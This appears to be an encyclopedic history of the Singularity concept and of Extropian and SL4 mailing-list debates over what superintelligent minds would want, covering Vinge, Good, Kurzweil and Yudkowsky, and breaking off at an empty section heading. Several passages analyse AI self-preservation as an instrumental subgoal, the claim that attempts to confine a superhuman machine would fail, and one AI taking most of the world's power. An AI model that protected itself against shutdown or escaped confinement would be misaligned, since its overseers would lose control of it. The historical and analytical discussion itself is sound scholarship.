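# The Singularity and the early dispute over what superintelligent minds would want

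## The people, the mailing lists and the question

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than humans take over technical progress. Those minds might be computer programs, or people who have altered their brains or moved into machines. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this meaning and set it out in a 1993 essay. Over the next decade or so, subscribers to a few mailing lists argued about whether it would happen, and how fast.

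They also argued about what a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would want. They disagreed about whether it would try to preserve itself, put its own interests first, or spread its descendants through space. Between about 1996 and 2006, most of this dispute took place on the Extropians mailing list and a newer one called SL4.

### Three claims under one word

People on the lists used "Singularity" loosely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who had by then spent a decade in these arguments, later tried to clarify its meanings (Yudkowsky 2007). He sorts the word's users into three schools and gives each a core claim, which a cautious person could accept, and a strong claim that goes much further.

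Vinge's school is the "event horizon". Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future with better brains will differ in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does.

The "accelerating change" school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that because technology helps to make more technology, future change will be faster than past change suggests. The strong version holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when a given invention, including AI, will arrive.

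Yudkowsky places himself in the third school, along with the British statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If people can build minds smarter than themselves, those minds can build the next ones better than people could, and the cycle repeats. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that superintelligence arrives before physical limits stop the process.

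Arithmetic shows the difference between the last two ideas. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Speed then grows exponentially but is finite at every date. Yudkowsky's early web essay *Staring into the Singularity*, listed in Nanotechnology Now's link guide, considers what happens when the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings happen in that time. This assumes that each doubling is no harder than the one before and that only thinking takes time. Real researchers also wait for experiments and factories. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent analysis, classifies explosions by these delays. AI might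 need to improve only software, or chip technology too, or also the production of chips, which is slowest because somebody has to build the plants.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to make forecasts about 2099 assumes that humans can foresee a world run by smarter minds and that those minds will not change the pace. Many texts of the period still shift between senses of "Singularity". The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* first presents the halving series, then a few lines later describes the Singularity as a horizon beyond which everything changes. Yudkowsky recalls that an older Extropian FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before development slows down.

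The sense of "Singularity" one holds affects the question about motives. Under the strong event-horizon claim, no human could answer it. Acceleration by itself has little bearing on it. The intelligence explosion makes it urgent, because a few minds, perhaps only one, could end up with most of the world's power, and a great deal would then depend on what they wanted.

### The Extropians

Most of the people who took up the question belonged to one small movement. Max O'Connor, a British student of philosophy and economics, moved to California in the late 1980s and renamed himself Max More as a reminder to always improve. He and a fellow graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait of the movement by an AI researcher who knew several members, dates the first issue to August or September 1988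 and puts its print run at 50 copies. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

The word "extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and an Extropian as someone who seeks to increase it. Extropianism was one form of transhumanism, the wider and looser movement that favours using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. More and Bell founded Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *Support our future*, the letter in which the institute announced its closure in 2006, though other accounts say 1992.

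The Observer (1995) described the members as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. According to *The Subculture*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, members greeted each other by interlacing fingers and shooting their hands towards the sky, and some came to parties dressed as space colonists. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans.

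In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002), a transhumanist of the democratic left, reports polls of the list's participants from February and March 2002. More than 80% were male and more than half were under 30. About 56% called themselves libertarians, anarchists or something similar. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, while 21% expected acceleration on all sides rather than a single event. These figures are rough because they cover only the people who chose to answer.

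Their politics probably had some influence on what they expected a superior mind to do. Most of these people admired markets, regarded self-interest as respectable, and had read Friedrich Hayek on how order can arise with nobody in charge. Some critics called the whole movement a religion.

### How the lists worked

The Extropians list began in 1991. Perry Metzger started it and soon handed it over, More (1996) told subscribers in *Re: History/archive of list*. The list was private for its first five years, partly so that people could say what they thought without their employers finding out. In the summer of 1996 the organisers changed the policy and opened a public web archive, so the record of the dispute starts then. Three years later Yudkowsky, believing that the older messages were gone, protested that someone had thrown away part of humanity's heritage. More assured him in *Re: Nextropians*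 that he had kept practically all of them.

Traffic on the Extropians list varied a good deal. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded a tally to the Cypherpunks, a list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. It showed 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet stretch of late May and early June. The archive's index, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, about 53 a day. Their subject lines range from human cloning and genetically modified trees to gun laws, soy, copyright, the FBI's email surveillance and whether Yudkowsky should change his name. That month's traffic was not unusual. According to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a programmer who put a searchable copy of the archive online in 2026 counted some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 1,350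 messages a month.

Economists and physicists argued with programmers and novelists on the mailing lists, and nobody had to establish credentials first. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea, and the guest list gives some idea of the circle. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 invitees, among them the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. The open part of the debate took place on the Extropians list. In a comment at the newsletter Roots of Progress, More says that the novelist Charles Stross drew the ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. He also credits several Extropians with creating Bitcoin, but gives no evidence for this in the comment.

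Subscribers to the list customarily copied the message they were answering and put their replies between its lines. In his note on the list's history, for example, More cuts Tim Freeman's message into six pieces and answers them one at a time. This method works very well for catching factual slips. It is much less useful when an argument's weak point is an assumption that neither party has written down, which is common in disputes about motives. Hanson said he organised the 1998 debate because conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Hughes adds that attacks on dissenters were common, and that some women left because of the adolescent style of argument.

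In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a smaller mailing list to remedy problems with the Extropians' list. He praised the Extropians at their best but relayed complaints that their list had too little about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He would approve every member of the new list. Someone could reply to an article and its author could respond, but the exchange had to end there. His rules excluded philosophy, ethics and morality and referred them to the Extropians, so the question of what a superintelligence would want stayed on their list, where anyone could join in.

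The SL4 mailing list allowed the question again. Its name comes from Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which ranks people by the ideas they can contemplate calmly. Level 0 is present-day technology, level 3 is nanotechnology or human-level AI, and level 4 is the Singularity. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a moderator and a preference for advanced topics over the basics. The list's own description, reproduced by the web directory Curlie, said a post needed at least one of four virtues: intelligence, fun, importance and future shock. SL4 was fading by 2011, and the blog post *Online Community Aging* (2011) charts its monthly postings alongside those of other fading communities.

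Posts on either list record what their writers thought at the time, and the writers knew their views could change. In June 2002, Yudkowsky described one of his positions as the best that "Yudkowsky-2001" could come up with, and still current as of "Yudkowsky-2002".

### The people who argued

Seven people appear repeatedly in the dispute. Robin Hanson, the economist, asked what competition any future creature would face. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the height of the Extropian exchanges, and from 2000 he worked at the Singularity Institute, which he had helped found to build a self-improving AI. Eugene Leitl, who wrote from Germany, thought about future minds much as a biologist thinks about populations. Robert Bradbury, a programmer who had gone into biotechnology, imagined the Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use all its energy. Den Otter, who signed with that name alone,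 cared most about how an individual could survive the Singularity. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on the encryption software PGP, was a careful and rather undogmatic reader of other people's arguments. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, joined later with a rival proposal for making AI safe.

In August 1999, a newcomer asked what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity. Leitl answered that the times might become too interesting for monkeys to survive, and that the way there led across a sea of turmoil. Yudkowsky (1999) replied "Untrue" in *Re: Singularity?*. He argued that, given a worldwide computer network, some code for a self-improving AI and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, everything would be over before anyone had time to panic. Leitl pictured a long upheaval involving many parties, while Yudkowsky pictured one very fast event.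 Much of their later disagreement about motives follows from this difference.

### Uploads

The superintelligences under discussion included uploaded humans as well as AIs. Many Extropians hoped to become superintelligent by uploading, which means having a computer take over the work of their brains. In the usual scheme, which nobody has carried out on a human brain, a machine scans the brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them. Programmers then build a model of how each part acts on the others, run it, and connect it to a robot body or to simulated surroundings. If the model is accurate enough, it behaves as the person would have.

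An upload's motives are easy to predict at first. On its first day it has the same wants and fears the person had the day before, including the fear of death. Prediction then gets harder, because an upload can run faster than a brain, copy itself and edit its own feelings, and nobody knows which feelings it would keep. An AI written from scratch doesn't start with a person's motives, so a claim that is obviously true of uploads may be false of it. In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a long message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2002) required that an AI entering the Singularity be at least as good as any upload, or society of uploads, that might have gone in its place.

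### Four questions about motives

"A superintelligence will want to survive" can mean at least four different things, and each needs different evidence. The participants often argued as if it were one claim.

One possible claim about the nature of minds is that anything intelligent enough to think about its own end will dread it. But every mind anyone had observed by 2000 was a product of evolution, so observation could not show whether that dread comes with intelligence or with being an animal.

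It can also be a claim about means. The lists distinguished a supergoal, which a mind wants for its own sake, from a subgoal, which the mind wants only because it leads to a supergoal. Yudkowsky built his design for a benevolent AI around this distinction in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from 2001.

Suppose a woman wants to see her mother on Sunday. Seeing her mother is the supergoal. Catching the 9:40 train is a subgoal, which she drops if her mother calls to say she will drive over instead. Even if the woman did not care at all whether she lived, she would still look both ways on the road to the station, because she has to be alive to see her mother. Staying alive is then a subgoal, even though she does not fear death. An AI with no feelings about its own end could protect itself for the same reason, and would stop once its continued existence no longer served its goal.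 In humans, the line between subgoals and supergoals can blur. People who first wanted money for what it buys sometimes end up wanting it for its own sake. Whether an artificial mind would change in the same way is a separate question.

Selection could also favor minds that survive and spread. Where many things copy themselves with small variations and compete for room, the kinds that last and spread become common, whether or not any of them wants to. This is a conclusion about the population, so a particular mind may be indifferent to its survival, but after enough time there will be few like it. The argument needs competitors, copying and time, which is why the exchange between Leitl and Yudkowsky matters so much. Selection would have many competitors to act on in Leitl's sea of turmoil, but it would have no population to act on if a single AI settled the outcome in an afternoon.

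The remaining claim is about what programmers can design into a mind and whether it will stay there. In the same 2002 message, Yudkowsky said he wanted a method that would lead to the same good AI whoever the programmers were, so that their personal faults did not become permanent features of the world. He complained that people thought he was asking how to keep AIs from turning on us. He proposed that the AI treat its makers' moral statements as evidence and work back from them to the emotions, such as sympathy, that all humans share.

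People easily slip from one of these claims to another in the middle of a sentence. "Evolution made every animal fight for its life, so a superintelligence will too" starts with a claim about selection and ends with one about the nature of minds. People often reply that a machine has no evolved instincts and so will not mind being switched off. That may be right about instincts, but it does not answer the example of the woman at the roadside. A programmer who says he will leave out the wish to survive is speaking only for his own machine, since someone else may build one that copies itself more readily.

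## Vinge's Singularity, 1983 to 1996

Vinge came to the idea through a practical difficulty in writing "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out what technology will make possible and then set a story there. On a scientific panel in 1982, it struck him that if people ever built a machine as intelligent as themselves, things would soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because the new ideas would no longer come from humans. He told this story in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, and said he first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel.

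In January 1983 Vinge wrote a column of some 900 words about the Singularity for the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, he compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and complains that it spoils realistic stories about interstellar travel. He argues that a story set more than a century ahead now needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand the world.

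In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite. Kelly (1995) asked Vinge about that sense of the word in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*. Vinge answered that he used the word because everything past the point is unknowable. His definition did not include infinite speed, as in the series of ever shorter doublings.

### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge's best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. In it, he credits two people who had seen part of the idea before him and says what each of them missed.

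The first is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the early computers. In his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation about technical progress that kept accelerating and seemed to approach an "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thinks von Neumann had in mind ordinary human progress, only faster. Vinge's own Singularity requires a mind greater than ours. Without one, he expects a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

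I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine could set off an intelligence explosion by designing better ones. It would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

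Vinge accepts this reasoning but complains that Good did not follow it to its "most disturbing consequences". Good was more hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of mankind depends on building the machine early. Vinge reread Good in 2003 while annotating his own essay. In those notes, reprinted with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he points out that Good had also suggested a partnership between humans and machines as a halfway stage. Good had proposed chess teams that combined people and computers, which Vinge had put forward in 1993 as his own suggestion.

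### The argument of 1993

Vinge lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But the routes are not independent, because he says the first three depend on better computer hardware, and in his 2003 notes he adds that the fourth does too, indirectly.

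Vinge uses an analogy with natural selection to argue that such a mind would speed up the pace of change. If winters get colder, a species of animal adapts by growing thicker fur over many generations, as the animals with thin fur die. A person can imagine being cold and sew a coat before the snow comes. Vinge describes this as running a simulation in the head, and says that it lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. A machine that ran its simulations much faster still would leave us behind as we left the other animals behind. It could also build its successor. In a 1998 reply that Hanson quoted on the Extropians list, Vinge still based his case on this comparison.

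The analogy makes a large acceleration believable because one has already happened, but it doesn't show how large the next will be. Imagining a coat helps only if the imagined coat behaves like a real one, and for many problems nobody can know whether a simulation is accurate without a real test. A mind that simulates a million times faster solves problems a million times faster only where its simulations are accurate.

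### Faster minds and different minds

Writers on superintelligence often don't make clear whether they mean a faster mind or a different kind of mind. Vinge named each separately, using "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that runs at high speed. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at a million times human speed, it would experience about 57,000 years in three weeks.

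"Strong superhumanity" is more than speed. Vinge admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like, but he uses a dog as an example. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would not. If the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first and then run fast, he says, we might see something different.

This argument is persuasive about dogs but less so about people, who write down what they learn and build on it. A thousand years of human research, done quickly, could produce a great deal, perhaps including a way to redesign the researchers. If so, weak superhumanity might lead to strong superhumanity.

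The distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman minds affects how much we can know about their motives. A person whose mind merely runs faster still wants what that person wanted before, so we can infer something about a weakly superhuman mind by looking at ourselves. Vinge thinks that most speculation is about minds like these, but that the strong kind is the better guide to the world after the Singularity. We have much less basis for saying what strongly superhuman minds would want.

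### The fate of Vinge's dates

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the previous thirty years.

The estimate rests mainly on hardware. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's window. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more than most people believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, the smaller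 gap would close in about 20 years and the larger in about 66, around 2058. Vinge conceded that if the second minority was right, the Singularity might never come, because hardware would stop improving before it matched the brain.

Vinge still called the window reasonable in his 2003 notes. He repeated it in notes for a talk to AI researchers (Vinge 2010), where he described the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. His other statements give different deadlines. The abstract of the 1993 paper predicts the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In 1996 he again said that computers would probably reach superhuman power within thirty years, or by 2026. When speaking to Kelly, he allowed fifty years, or until 2045.

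The Singularity did not happen before 2005, which is consistent with the early limit of Vinge's forecast. As of October 2026, the main window has a little over four years left, closing at the end of 2030. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defines the event as making, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Nobody has done that yet, so the forecast has neither come true nor failed.

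Vinge also worked out what would happen if the Singularity failed to arrive. By 2003 he had decided that software was a greater obstacle than hardware, because people might have all the computing power they needed and be unable to organise it. He proposed, half in jest, a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware improved a millionfold instead of a thousandfold, the gain in software would only double. In the 2007 talk he lists the symptoms of such a failure, which do not describe the computer industry of 2026. Large software projects would fail so badly that their owners abandoned them, customers would stop wanting better chips because nobody could use them, and manufacturers would slow down.

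### Competition, tools and inferiors

Vinge's firmest claim about motives is about human ones. He writes that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids such work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thinks progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. The argument is strong where a ban binds only some competitors. But Vinge doesn't discuss whether governments that were all so frightened could agree to inspect one another, and his reasons don't justify calling the Singularity "inevitable".

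Vinge expected the same rivalry to influence which machines people build, through the choices of human customers. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competing builders would come to prefer machines without them. He also believed that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail.

Vinge thought such a machine would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits did not design humans, whose wants came from their own evolutionary history, whereas a machine's builders have at least some chance to decide what it will want. Superior ability alone also does not determine whom a mind serves, since parents are far more capable than their babies and yet spend their nights working for them. Later in the essay, Vinge partly concedes the point about builders, writing that we are the initiators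 and have some freedom over the starting conditions. He compares this to setting off an avalanche, where a small push can have a large effect but nobody can be sure which push is right.

Machines that did not serve us might wipe us out, but Vinge does not think this is necessarily the worst case. Large minds might keep human-level ones as components. Some of these might only process signals, while others might be so devoted to one task that we would treat their devotion as a mental illness.

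Vinge contrasts this with the "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s and attributed it to Good, but never found the source. He asked for help in the notes to the 1993 paper, and the 2013 reprint still has no reference. A shorter version of the essay, also from 1993 and titled *Technological Singularity*, omits the rule.

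Vinge calls the rule a wonderful, paradoxical idea and reports that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. The ordinary golden rule often benefits those who follow it, since the other party can return a kindness or take revenge, but a rabbit can do neither. A mind might still have a selfish reason to be kind if it expected to meet something greater, which might judge it by how it had treated those below. A mind sure of its place at the top would lack that reason and would have to be kind because it wanted to be. Vinge gives no argument that it would be kind. He says only that if humans could follow the rule, this might tell us something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

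### Fang and talon

Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification" would be safer than his other routes to superintelligence. It means making people more intelligent, alone or in teams, with networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. It looked easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems, and it would let humans take part in what came next. But towards the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he admits that he can't call it safe. Humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them regard competition as deadly, and amplified humans would keep that baggage while becoming much more powerful. One of his informal reviewers feared that amplification would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge suggests that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

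The suggestion goes against the common intuition that a superhuman mind would be easier to trust if it started out human. He still held this view in 2010, when he wrote that a sudden amplification of human intelligence would not be especially safe, since people are naturally bloody-minded, but that a gradual one might be.

In effect, he is saying that ruthlessness is a legacy of evolution and that intelligence can exist without it. That is plausible, but leaving it out would remove only one source of conflict. A mind with no inherited fear of death may still protect itself because it has a task to finish. And if Vinge is right that competition favours machines without strict rules, rival builders could make their machines ruthless to some degree anyway.

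Vinge's closing pages raise a further difficulty about the self that a superhuman mind would be trying to preserve. He argues that a mind that never grows can't live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. A mind that does grow will one day look back at what it was and may feel little kinship with it. He told Kevin Kelly that a mind a million or a billion times larger than a person's would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles the fertilised egg they grew from, and that this begins to sound like death. Kelly objected that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly. When Kelly asked whether the egg had died to become him, Vinge compared a person to a thimble of dark blue dye. A bathtub of water is still quite blue after the dye is poured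 in, and some blue remains when the bath is poured into a swimming pool, but in the end, he said, it is like emptying the thimble into the Atlantic.

Superhuman minds might also copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Vinge attributes this to how fast they could communicate. Humans exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which are so slow that each of us stays a separate person, but minds with much faster links could share memories and reasoning directly. If one of them split in two for a day's work and the halves rejoined in the evening with everything both had learned, it would be hard to say that anyone had died. Predictions that a superhuman mind will want to survive or will put itself first depend on it having a self with fixed boundaries, and Vinge's strongly superhuman minds might not have one.

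### Bacteria and corporations

Three years later he developed this into an account of competition without death. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for a British science fiction convention on the theme of evolution, Vinge (1996) argues that people fear the subject because they think of large animals, where one succeeds at another's expense and the loser dies without offspring. He offers two other models.

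The first model is bacteria. They compete and eat one another, but they also pass genes directly between very different types, so a losing strain often contributes to later solutions. Vinge compares the whole kingdom to a library of about four billion years of solutions, most of them unused but few lost. That is why bacteria are so good at evading our antibiotics. The second model is the business corporation. Companies fail, but few of their people die as a result, and they take what they know to the next firm. Companies can also merge and divide, so the competitors keep changing size.

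Vinge thinks these models will fit the period after the Singularity much better than the way humans treat animals does. He imagines a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds form to work on a hard problem and later break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. Those that lose a competition keep taking part. He finds this world frightening too, because no self lasts in it, but he says it need not be cruel.

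How comforting this is depends on who counts as the loser. Bacteria die in enormous numbers, even if little disappears from the bacterial library. The staff of a bankrupt company have lives outside it to return to, but a mind that existed only as part of a larger mind might have none if the larger mind broke up or found a better component. Vinge seems to have seen this problem later. In his 2010 notes, he asks what the unit of natural selection will be in the new era and says the answer may matter more than anything else for long-term optimism.

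### How much an unknowable future allows

Vinge made these predictions about a future he repeatedly called unknowable, and "completely" so when he spoke to Kelly. In 2007 he wrote that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, and that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If he meant this literally, he had no basis for predicting fast communication, merging selves or competition without killing.

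Vinge makes better sense on a more modest reading, in which we can't foresee what a smarter mind will think of but might still know something about the conditions under which it thinks. He told the science fiction newsletter Prometheus (1999) that the crux of his version is that we, or something we make, become a good deal smarter than we are, and that this produces the unknowability. His wording often fits this reading. In 1993 he says that he has only analogies for what comes afterwards, and he speaks of "best guesses".

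But Vinge's analogies support different conclusions. He uses the rise of humanity to show that we can't see ahead, since no animal could have foreseen us, and also to predict how badly we might fare. In 1996 he prefers comparisons with bacteria and corporations. Someone who knew nothing about posthuman minds would have no grounds for choosing between these analogies. Vinge chooses because he expects fast links to weaken the boundaries between minds, and ordinary humans can examine that expectation.

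It probably holds less well where communication is slow. Vinge allows in the 1996 essay that nodes with slow connections to the rest will keep their own identities. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so minds around different stars could not share their thoughts as they had them. They would remain separate selves, and the older, bloodier competition could return between them.

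## Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the dispute about speed

Vinge defined the Singularity by the arrival of minds greater than ours and left open how fast change would then proceed. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead emphasizes speed, defining the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and widely that it irreversibly alters human life. Speed also matters for what superintelligent minds would want, because selection can shape their motives only if it has time and competing minds to act on.

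Kurzweil put forward his "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 best-seller, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to the magazine profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001), the book revived a debate about machine intelligence that had languished for years. He argued for the law at length in a web essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and gave a tidier mathematical version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

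### The law and its data

Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers make further improvement quicker. He thinks biological evolution worked the same way and treats technology as its continuation. In a second loop, people spend more on computing as it becomes better value, and the extra spending speeds up the improvement.

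Critics usually object that exponential growth always runs out of something, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology improves slowly, then fast, and then levels off, but he expects engineers to switch to another method when that happens. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. The four earlier changes are decent evidence that engineers look hard for a replacement, but they don't guarantee that one will be ready next time.

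His best data come from 49 well-known calculators and computers, going back to the machines of the 1890 US census. He plotted how many instructions per second each could perform for $1,000, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. By his reckoning, this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that the Depression, the world wars and the Cold War had no visible effect on the curve.

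Kurzweil applies the law to progress in general, but his evidence for this is much thinner. He claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will produce the equivalent of about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a steady doubling every ten years would give nearly 15,000. But measuring the rate of progress requires a unit of progress, and he has only a list of milestones that he picked himself, such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web.

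Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on the unit of measurement. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, charts the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. They rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, although hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. The author concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear gains. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, which is odds of 16 to 9, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. Measured by the odds of winning, the same results show exponential growth.

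### Exponential, double-exponential and finite-time growth

Kurzweil's equations link two quantities. V is the power of computers per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, where c₁ is a constant. He also assumes that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give

dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

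Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much already exists, like money at compound interest. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil thinks the assumptions are cautious, because inventions often multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them.

But computing power on his chart doubled faster and faster. To explain this, he adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially on its own. Then dW/dt = c₂NV, and W grows double-exponentially. In double-exponential growth, such as 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, the number of zeros doubles at each step, whereas in exponential growth, such as 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, it rises by one. The final formula in the 2001 essay mistakenly has the square of time in the exponent, which gives growth faster than exponential but slower than double-exponential. The 2005 appendix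 corrects this.

In the appendix Kurzweil also considers dW/dt = Wᵃ. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is even slightly more than 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil doubts this can describe the real world. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential.

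The three kinds of growth can look very similar on a graph. The table shows how they differ if the first doubling takes two years.

| Growth | Years for each doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| Double-exponential | about 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … | about 6 years | about 15 years |
| Finite-time (a = 2) | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

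Under double-exponential growth, the doubling times keep getting shorter, but their sum has no upper limit, so W never becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical" phase of growth, which looks infinite to people today but remains finite. The formula he fitted to his machines gives a doubling time of about fourteen months in 2000 and about eight months in 2045. He chose 2045 as the year of the Singularity, but nothing in the curve distinguishes it from the years around it.

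### Doublings in subjective time

Yudkowsky's halving series, which adds up to four years, is the finite-time case in the table. He announced *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians in November 1996, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), and included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

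Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the opening of Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky first states that computing speed doubles every two years, then changes this to "every two years of work", and finally to "every two subjective years of work". The argument depends on the word "subjective", because designers who run on the chips they design finish two subjective years of work in less calendar time after each doubling.

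The series assumes that factories could work extremely fast. The thirty-first doubling would take about six hundredths of a second, and in that time somebody would have to design new chips, make them and move the designers onto them. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so machines could still become far faster than brains. He also distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

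Yudkowsky applied his series to the computing speeds of the day and got a date of 2021. Papworth paired this date with a joke that, because the number of Elvis impersonators had risen from 170 to 85,000, they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Chalmers notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument from hardware. Yudkowsky had also come to dislike the use of "Singularity" to refer to rising graphs of processing power. In July 2001 he sent the Extropians a copy of a letter in which he told a programmers' magazine that this was not the word's historical meaning.

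### Hanson's objection

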